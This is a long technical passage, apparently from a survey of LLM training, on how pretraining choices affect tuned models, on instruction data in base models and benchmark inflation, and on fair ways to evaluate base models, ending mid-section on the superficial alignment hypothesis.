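Once different kinds of data can overlap, developers have to decide when to add each. Liu and colleagues pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens of web text, adding specialized data partway through, and then fine-tuned them. With the two smallest models, they varied when they added code and its share of the mixture. An 80% share gave the best results after fine-tuning when they added code after 12 billion tokens, but it was much worse than a 10% share when they added code after 105 billion, so raising the share did not make up for a late start.

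Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. But their learning rate also fell throughout pretraining, so when they added code late, the model was further into training and its updates were also smaller. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Mixing code into pretraining lowered loss, but mixing in instruction data did not. When the FLAN collection made up 5% of the mixture from about two-thirds of the way through pretraining, the largest model's loss on LIMA after tuning on LIMA was 3.316, the same as without FLAN. Making code 20% of the mixture cut the loss on a Python dataset from 2.174 to 1.888. Liu and colleagues find that early data helps most when the final task is far from web text, and general instructions may be closer to it. But they measured loss and did not judge the answers, so they could have missed a change in how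 well the model followed requests.

Some researchers want to move safety training earlier too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that safety training done only in post-training may change a model's behavior but leave its capabilities mostly unchanged. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) puts examples of refusals and moral education into the pretraining data. It then fine-tunes the models on harmless math problems, which can weaken safety training, and measures how often attacks get a harmful answer. Adding refusals lowered this rate by 8.5 percentage points, to 25.1%, and moral education brought the largest improvement. So values taught early can survive at least some later training, even if later data usually has more influence.

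*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models were safest in ordinary use when the safety data entered midway through pretraining rather than at the start. But starting earlier made models easier to steer with methods that take safety into account while generating text.

### The cost of a long wait

Longer pretraining usually gives a better base model, but it can make the tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions. It also did about 2% worse on general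 benchmarks, roughly matching a model pretrained on half as much text. The researchers did not see this decline in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they leave open whether it would appear with more pretraining.

They attribute the decline to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Tuning also changes the weights, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining. Smaller updates reduce the damage but can leave the model less well tuned.

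Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the falling learning rate and less to the number of tokens. Two of the models they examined, SmolLM3 and Apertus, kept a constant rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant, even though tokens kept accumulating, and jumped when the rate fell. Forgetting after tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3. The timing is persuasive, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove cause. The number of tokens may still matter, because when Springer and colleagues trained small models whose rates all fell to zero, more tokens still made the models more sensitive.

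Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the obvious remedy of never lowering the learning rate. Their base model with 8 billion weights scored 0.8 points below the best conventional one, but 1.1 points above after instruction tuning. Their model with 1 billion weights went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead. These margins are small, but they show that the better of two base models can be the worse one after tuning.

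### How a small last stage can dominate

In an extreme case from the logic-puzzle experiment, the staged model with two passes at the high learning rate saw about 1 billion tokens of solutions after 20 billion of ordinary text. Its loss on ordinary text was 12.4 afterward, worse than the 10.8 it would have scored by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 55.1% to 25.0%, about the same as guessing. A tester who had only this model might wrongly conclude that pretraining had taught it no science.

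Ordinary instruction tuning is far gentler than that run, in which the learning rate peaked at twenty times the one used to tune OLMo 2 and the data covered a single kind of puzzle. But nothing in the tuning loss directly rewards a model for keeping what it learned in pretraining, so a developer watching only that loss might not notice what the model has lost. Rofin and colleagues tuned several 1-billion-weight models at different learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the instruction data equally well. The models tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's. Two tuned models can therefore fit the same instructions equally well but differ in how much they reveal about their base model.

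## Base models that have already seen instructions

Comparing a tuned model with its base model isolates the effect of tuning only if the base model never trained on instructions, and many recent base models did. Some trained on a little question-and-answer text from the web, while others trained on billions of tokens of data that developers also use for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so being a base model is a matter of degree.

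### How instructions get into pretraining

Developers add much of this data on purpose, usually in mid-training. OLMo 2's mid-training pool includes 17 billion tokens from the FLAN collection, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a model trained on a given text. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mixture of 100 billion tokens, including 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from Tülu 3's SFT dataset. The Tülu 3 data alone is larger than all of OLMo 2's SFT data, which is an estimated 0.65 billion tokens. Five sets of synthetic reasoning text, some of it from other companies' models, added about 6.5 billion more.

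The same data can end up in other developers' base models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training three versions of the model on variants of Olmo 3's mixture and then averaging their weights.

Ordinary web pages also contain instruction-like text. Forums and help sites consist largely of questions followed by answers, and pages collected since late 2022 include chatbot conversations that people posted. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) counts text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as instruction data alongside FLAN. Developers know how many tokens they took from FLAN, but counting the pages with instruction-like text in a web crawl is much harder.

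Some practices fall between these two routes. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that a data company generated about 6.5 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, Arcee AI's model with 400 billion weights, by rephrasing web pages. Some pages were turned into question-answer pairs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures partly by checking which ones did best on benchmarks. This can favour text that resembles test questions, even if nobody labels it as instructions.

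### Base models that answer without being asked to

When a base model answers a bare question, that is one sign that it has already seen instruction data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 math problems with no template and no examples. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response tried to answer the problem or just continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was right. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models tried more often with a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure base model".

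The Qwen models also got more problems right without a template. Across five math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 0.0% with the conversation template that suited DeepSeek, and 23.8% with four worked examples. Worked examples usually help a base model, so the lower score with them is suspicious. Qwen's developers had used question-answer pairs in pretraining the math models, and the researchers hypothesize that the model saw each question and its answer joined as one text.

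Qwen2.5 base models seem likely to have seen instruction data during pretraining, but their ability to answer math problems is weak evidence by itself, because textbooks also print solutions after problems. Testing the models on a wider range of requests would give better evidence. This matters for reinforcement learning research because many projects that trained "directly on a base model" used Qwen2.5. If it was pretrained on instruction data, those projects started from something closer to an SFT model.

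### What 7% of the data changed

A cleaner way to measure the effect is to train the same model with and without instruction data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, did this at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They trained a checkpoint of Index-1.9B, which has 1.9 billion weights, from just before the learning rate began to fall, in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. One run used natural text with a raised share of books, academic papers and encyclopedias. The other used the same mixture plus 7% instruction data, or about 14 billion tokens at the released model's batch size.

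| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.75% | 51.21% | +7.46 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 42.35% | 49.79% | +7.44 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 43.61% | 52.41% | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 42.75% | 59.57% | +16.82 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 61.61% | 78.86% | +17.25 |
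| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage ends) | 63.21% | 57.80% | −5.41 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 12.81% | 28.89% | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20% | 18.29% | +6.09 |

Li and colleagues summarize the effect as a gain of about 7 points on MMLU and similar gains on most other tests, but the gains on ARC and GSM8K are more than twice as large. The HumanEval gain is less impressive than it looks, since it amounts to solving ten more of the test's 164 problems. The score fell on HellaSwag, the test closest to ordinary text prediction.

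Scores rose sharply in both runs as the learning rate fell. Comparing the second run only with the starting checkpoint would therefore have overstated the effect of the instruction data.

Bilibili also released full versions of both models. Index-1.9B-Pure was trained without instruction data, while Index-1.9B-Base was trained on some as the learning rate fell. Across six tests, Pure averages 50.6%, about the same as Llama 2 7B, while Base averages 64.9%, well above Llama 2 13B. Most of the difference came from the instruction data added near the end of training, but a leaderboard reader could easily conclude that Bilibili had found a much better way to pretrain small models.

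Li and colleagues describe this as inflation of benchmark scores. That description is fair if the instruction data mainly taught the model how tests work, but less fair if it taught the model arithmetic. Their experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and they do not report what happens when both versions get the same instruction tuning.

### Preparing every model equally

Instruction data made up 2.5% of the pretraining mixture for UltraBERT, an encoder, which is a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Park and colleagues credit this data with the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions before any tuning. In their preliminary experiments, varying the proportions of the datasets over the course of training barely affected results after fine-tuning. They suggest that the mixture changes which tokens a model tends to predict, and so how capable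 it appears in zero-shot and few-shot tests, but has little effect on its underlying knowledge.

The claim about zero-shot and few-shot scores is a hypothesis, and results from encoders may not apply well to chatbots. In the same paper, encoders' test scores after fine-tuning stopped improving after one or two trillion tokens, while a chatbot-style model kept improving.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested a similar idea on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They use the term "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of how a model will be tested. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining, and fitted this formula to the scores:

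$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast they improve after that. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $\theta$ is the gap between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation.

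They correct for this by giving every model the same task training before testing it. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems. They trained each model on three passes through the data.

| Test | Gap before the correction | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
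| ARC-Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The gaps nearly vanished because the older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some of the older models had started at the level of random guessing. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created a gap by giving copies of the older models one pass of task training. This put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the task reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

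The last two rows of the table come from a test of what the newer models had learned. ARC and HellaSwag prompts normally don't list the answer options, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by more than 11 points. The questions were the same, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. When MMLU's options were not listed, the gap on that benchmark shrank to 0.8 points.

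This may explain why instruction data lowered HellaSwag scores by 5 points in Bilibili's controlled runs, while in the released pair, Base beats Pure by 18 points (80.7% against 62.6%). For the released models, Li and colleagues scored HellaSwag both by the text of the options and by their letters, and reported the higher score. If the controlled runs used only the text, the gain would not have appeared there.

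The correction also changes how base models compare. Before it, every model in the older Pythia family, which probably saw few test-like questions, did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K. Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining, led Llama 2. After the correction, all three families improved with computation in much the same way. The older models also began to beat guessing on MMLU with less computation, at $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations after 64,000 training examples, down from about $10^{22}$. Abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models can therefore be present in smaller ones that have not learned the format of the test.

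The case is strong for MMLU because the gap also disappears without extra training when the answer options are not listed. There is no such check for GSM8K, and its correction used about 200 million tokens of worked math, enough to teach some of the skill as well as reveal it. Models that score equally after this training may still have known different amounts of math before it.

### Two base models from one training run

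Arcee AI offered a more direct remedy by releasing two base models from the Trinity Large training run. TrueBase is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into the run, before the learning rate fell, and Base is from the end, after 17 trillion. In its announcement, *Trinity Large*, the company writes that most base releases have "some instruction data baked in" and that TrueBase has none.

Sources disagree about the training that came between TrueBase and Base. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists the amount of instruction data in Base as "None". But VentureBeat reported that TrueBase predates the second and third phases of pretraining, when developers typically introduce such data. Sirovatka and colleagues describe those phases as shifting towards math, code and science, and name no instruction datasets in them. However, they list FLAN and other instruction-style data in the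 mixture for context extension, the training that lets a model handle longer inputs. They included this data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

The introduction to Base's model card includes context extension in the model's training, but the known limitations section rules it out. The card also lists a context length of 512,000 tokens, far beyond the 8,192 used in pretraining, so Base probably did go through context extension and probably saw some instruction data.

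TrueBase is cleaner but may still have been trained on questions and answers. The technical report describes the three phases as the same mixture in different proportions, so the rephrased web pages were probably in the first phase too.

| Test | TrueBase | Base | Preview (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 40.9% | 43.9% | 63.3% |

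The TrueBase scores come from Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*. Unlike Bilibili's pair, TrueBase and Base differ in much more than instruction data. Base was trained on 7 trillion more tokens, with a larger share of math and code and a falling learning rate, and any of these differences could have raised its scores.

### What to know about a checkpoint

Before treating a checkpoint as untouched by instruction data, a researcher needs to know what it trained on in every phase, including mid-training and context extension, which a short description of the pretraining data may leave out. The researcher also needs to know whether the developers rewrote web pages as questions and answers, how recent the web text is, and whether they used benchmark scores to choose the data. It also matters how far the learning rate had fallen when the checkpoint was saved, since scores can jump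 as it falls, whatever the data.

Which checkpoint to use depends on the question. Measuring what post-training added requires comparing the tuned model with the exact checkpoint that entered SFT, even if that checkpoint had already seen instructions. Trinity's Preview scores nearly 24 points higher than TrueBase on MMLU-Pro, but Base already had 14 of those points, so comparing Preview with TrueBase would overstate the gain from tuning. These figures are rough because Arcee tested its base and tuned models with separate suites.

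To learn what ordinary text alone can teach, a researcher needs a model trained without instruction data but otherwise in the same way as the model being studied. Index-1.9B-Pure comes close, but such models are rare. Without one, giving all the models the same task training before testing them can make a comparison of their abilities fairer. It can't show how a base model responds to a bare question, because the extra training changes that behaviour.

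## How to test a base model fairly

A base model can work out the right answer to a test question and still score zero. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan's blog post about a paper of the same name, gives an example from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Mimi picks up 24 seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The base model correctly calculated that Leigh had 16. It then repeated the question, answered 8, explained why the answer was 16, and started the question again. The grader searched for "#### 16", which the model never wrote.

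Someone who saw only the score might conclude that pretraining had not taught the model this arithmetic. Testers can avoid that mistake by changing only how they prompt the model or read its output. They can also train it a little, but then they have to work out what the training added.

### Comparing the answer options

With a multiple-choice question, the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester places each option after the question in turn and reads off the probability the model gives it. For a question $x$ and an option made of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$, a common score is

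$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(o_i \mid x, o_{<i}).$$

Dividing by $n$ is length normalization. Without it, long options are at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1.

Suppose a base model is given the question "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and its most likely next token, with a probability of 0.55, begins another quiz question. If the model writes freely, always choosing its most likely token, it produces more quiz questions and scores zero. Its probabilities for the four answer options are more informative than that score.

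| Option | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole option | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 0.04, 0.90 | 0.036 | −1.66 |
| oxygen | 0.05 | 0.050 | −3.00 |
| carbon monoxide | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.002 | −3.11 |
| nitrogen | 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

The model correctly chooses carbon dioxide when the options are scored by average log-probability, but it would have chosen oxygen if they were scored by the probability of the whole option. Averaging also introduces a bias, because "dioxide" is a likely word after "carbon" whatever the question. This helps the right answer here but could help a wrong one elsewhere. Scoring the options again without the question would show how much of the preference comes from the phrase alone.

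Option scoring involves no training, so it measures the base model. However, it only measures the model's preference among the options supplied, which can differ from the answer the model would generate. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used trick problems. In one, a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The coat costs 1.50 dollars, but the tempting answer is 3. Small base models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but much preferred unusual answers to either. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Comparing only the right and tempting answers could therefore make the small models look like better reasoners.

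### Measuring a probability or asking for a judgement

Many testers ask a model about language when they could measure its predictions directly. A tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

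In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to choose the more plausible of two words (whether "The archer released the" should end in "arrow" or "interview"), to judge whether a sentence was good English, and to pick the better of two sentences. They worded the prompt for each question in three ways. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, and the two approaches agreed less when the question was less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Five of their six models had been instruction-tuned, so tuning doesn't remove the problem.

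The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees, arguing that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence, since extra time lets people correct a slip but doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model assigns to a sentence may contain relevant information that the model fails to use when asked about that sentence. Their reply seems right for cases like the keys, because a model that reliably prefers "are" after the bare phrase has learned something about agreement, however it answers the question.

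Hu and Frank tested whether such extra demands lower the scores of weaker models more. They took the idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the words. Hu and Frank compared easier and harder ways of testing four abilities in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap between the two kinds of test shrank significantly as models grew for every ability except solving trick problems, though it changed little with size in the older Pythia models. In ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the easier tests revealed abilities earlier in training. When scores rise with model size, part of the rise may therefore reflect a better ability to handle the demands of the test.

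These measurements require access to token probabilities, which companies can withhold. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped offering arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Worked examples and simpler prompts

For open-ended questions the model has to write an answer, so the prompt must make an answer the likely continuation. To do this, *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with several solved problems, each labelled "Problem:" and "Solution:", with the final answer in a fixed form. The new problem follows with its solution left blank. The program stops the model if it writes "Problem:" again.

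Luan and colleagues compared this prompt with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. They tested each prompt with and without worked examples. The table gives average accuracy on five math tests and one logic test.

| Base model | Instruction only | Instruction with examples | Problem and solution labels only | Labels with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 36.9% |
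| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5% | 12.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.7% | 22.0% | 13.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 35.6% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.5% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 60.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B scores far below the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B when given the instruction alone, but only about six points below it with the full prompt. The Qwen models need much less help from the prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that they saw instruction data in pretraining. Adding examples to the instruction lowered their average scores, although Luan and colleagues write that examples always help. The instruction prompt has no "Problem:" label, so perhaps nothing stopped the models from going on to write another question.

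The full prompt improved more than the format of the answers. Luan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark one model's answers without regard to format. On CMath, a set of Chinese elementary-school problems, this raised the score with the instruction alone from 20.6% to only 22.7%, compared with 53.9% for the full prompt. The worked examples must have led the model to solve more problems, maybe by prompting it to reason in steps or by showing it a method to copy. The examples don't change the weights, so this is still a test of the base model, but it measures what the model can do when shown solved problems.

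BOSE handles multiple choice by leaving out the lettered list and scoring the text of each option after the question. To find out whether this gives steadier results during pretraining, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of checkpoints and $P$ the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher. The result is 1 if scores always rise and about 0 if they move at random. For models with roughly 1 billion weights, the result rose from 0.64 to 0.85 on MMLU and from 0.38 to 0.78 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Averaged over all nine tests, the gain was 0.13 at this size and 0.08 for models twice as large. The smaller models gained only 0.07 on average across the six open-ended tests. On one of these, Minerva Math, scores became less steady at both sizes.

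A score can rise steadily and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also compared the ranking of base models with that of their tuned versions. For six Llama models on CMath, 11 of the 15 pairs were in the same order before and after tuning when the base models were tested with the instruction prompt, and 14 were with the new prompt. Across the six tests, switching to the new prompt raised the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.78. But these models range from 1 to 70 billion weights, which makes them easy to rank. Among 16 of Ant Group's own checkpoints, each tuned afterwards, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.26, which is still a weak basis for choosing a checkpoint. A perfect correlation may not be attainable, since the better of two base models sometimes becomes the worse one after tuning.

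### Plain transcripts and borrowed templates

A tester can also present the question as a plain transcript of a conversation, with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" marking the turns. This format resembles interviews and posted chats, so a reply is a natural continuation. The program can stop the model when the model starts writing the next user turn.

Using the tuned version's chat template is riskier. The template's special tokens may never have appeared in the base model's training data, in which case the model has learned nothing about what should follow them. If mid-training included conversations in that template, the model may answer fluently, but the test then partly measures the effect of those conversations.

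The choice of prompt format can greatly affect a base model's score. In an experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the template that suited DeepSeek's base models reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero. It would be fairer to try several formats on each model and choose among them using separate practice questions. A tester who picks the best format using the test questions will overestimate the model.

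### Training the prompt

A network turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors that don't correspond to words, so nobody could write it as text. The tester puts these vectors before the question and trains them on examples without changing the model's weights.

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) tried this on 7 models and 7 datasets. They trained 10 vectors for 80 steps, using about 640 examples from each dataset's training split. For a model with 7 billion weights, the vectors contain about 42,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model's weight count, and training takes a minute and a half.

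The researchers scored format and knowledge separately. For open-ended questions, another language model checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response and whether the format was correct. For multiple choice, they measured knowledge by option scoring. According to Erkan's post, the share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100% during training, while knowledge stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 steps to learn and open-ended ones about 80.

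This is good evidence that the vectors taught mostly format, though the measure of knowledge favors an untrained model on open-ended questions. A model that keeps repeating a question has more chances to mention the right number than one that stops after a single answer, so if both score the same, the second may have become more accurate. The soft prompt also changed more than the last line of the seashell answer, adding calculations in double angle brackets like those in GSM8K's own solutions.

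Soft prompts trained with a different aim can change how a model reasons. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), a soft prompt closed 78% of the gap between a student model and its teacher, mainly by leading the student to check intermediate results. After stating a result, the student now often wrote "But" or "Check", where before it had tended to continue with "Thus". Reading the vectors wouldn't have revealed this, because 84 to 100% of the vectors in six models' soft prompts were still closest to the word they had started from in training.

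A soft prompt might also learn which answers are common in a dataset. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) used soft prompts to draw facts from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Tuning the prompts greatly increased the number of facts BERT got right. The tuned prompts still helped somewhat when the test answers were all different from the training answers, so they had learned more than which answers are common.

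Erkan and colleagues' reason for stopping at 80 steps suggests a practical limit. Until nearly all the answers have the right format, a rising score may just mean that fewer correct answers are being marked wrong for their format. If the score keeps rising after that, the model is probably learning the task from the prompt.

For developers, soft prompts are mainly useful for comparing base models without fully post-training each one. Erkan and colleagues counted how many swaps of neighbouring models it takes to turn the base ranking into the post-trained ranking. Soft prompts predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably than ordinary prompts did. With ordinary prompts, many base models scored close to zero and the sorting program put them in alphabetical order, so some of the apparent agreement between the base and post-trained rankings was accidental.

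### Training the weights on format alone

Brief fine-tuning goes further than prompting because it changes the model's weights. A tester could train the model on a few dozen questions that any candidate model can answer, such as "What is 2 + 3?", each followed by an answer in the required form. This would teach the model to give one answer and stop, without using up space in the prompt.

Training a base model on easy examples can change more than the format of its answers. Hewitt and colleagues tuned base models only on math, and the models also got better at answering general requests. After even narrow training, a tester can no longer use the model to learn how the base model responds to instructions. To check whether the content of the examples mattered, the tester can train a second copy on the same examples with the answers shuffled among the questions. If that copy improves about as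 much on the test, the content probably contributed little.

Training a base model before testing it becomes task training once the training questions resemble the test, as in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction, and the score no longer describes the base model. Pass@k, which checks whether any of several sampled answers is right, requires no training. Another method measures how much help a model needs by finding the length of the shortest program that brings it to a given score.

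### Prediction loss on held-out text

A tester can also do without questions and measure how well the base model predicts text that was not in its training data. The score is the pretraining loss averaged over the tokens, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Predicting text is what the model was pretrained to do, so there is no answer format to get wrong. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025), soft prompts of up to 64 vectors did not lower the loss of three small Pythia models on the kind of text they were trained on.

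In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its own base models, using held-out code as the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt it as a common yardstick, partly to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%.

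The losses look close together for models so different in ability, and a loss value alone doesn't show which abilities a model has. Loss is averaged over all tokens, including many that are easy to predict, such as closing brackets, and few that depend on solving a hard problem.

Loss also doesn't measure changes made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the published losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models are almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this effect from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions had equal loss, scores on a combined index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points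 a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Whether the same holds for closed models is uncertain.

Comparing losses between developers' models takes some care because their tokenizers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 800 on a file. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, although they predicted the file equally well. Ivanov corrected for this. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not be corrected for it, even though the company changed tokenizers with GPT-4o.

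The choice of test text could also matter. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and one criticism is that newer models have an advantage on a code test because they train on more code. Ivanov found similar overall results on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, which weakens that criticism but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models. Ivanov also gives an extreme example of loss failing to reflect ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, but could be as capable as any other model.

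## How much pretraining supplies and tuning only makes reachable

A better prompt can raise a base model's score by tens of points without changing its weights. This suggests that much of what a tuned model can do was already there after pretraining, but researchers disagree about how much. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the boldest answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during ...". On this view, alignment, meaning instruction tuning and preference optimization, teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

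### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with responses, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They tuned Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on this set and called the result LIMA. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other tuned models.

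The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B. The Alpaca comparison is the most informative because Alpaca was tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples, while the companies' models also differed from LIMA in their pretraining. In a separate test, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of smaller models. Tuning them on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise their grades, but using training data with better responses and more varied prompts did.

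Each of LIMA's 1,000 tuning examples contained only one exchange, yet the model could refer back to earlier remarks in a conversation. It still failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 longer dialogues to the examples and tuned the base model again. The new model failed on only 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how to refer back to earlier remarks, so pretraining had probably supplied most of this ability. However, the test covered only ten conversations.

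A small set of tuning examples did less well at teaching the model when to refuse. LIMA's data had 13 examples of refusal, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food, the model recommended a drug.

These tests are better evidence about style than about capabilities, because they mostly measured which answers people liked and did not test whether LIMA could solve hard problems with definite answers.

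### Few weights, or only a prompt

Two other arguments for the hypothesis rest on how little of the model has to change. The first is that tuning can work with methods such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, usually with less than 1% as many weights as the model. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the smallest LoRA add-on is the product of one column and one row, which together hold 8,192 numbers. The second argument is that prompting alone can make a base model follow instructions. Lin and colleagues, who found that tuning shifts few tokens, did this with a prompt called URIAL, which combines an explanation of the task with a few examples.

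A thousand examples, a million weights and a page of prompt are hard to compare, and any of them can seem small beside pretraining. One research group, for instance, compressed the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per weight. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is still about 3 billion bits, roughly 100 times the size of GSM8K, a dataset a developer could use to tune the model instead.

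### The length of the shortest program

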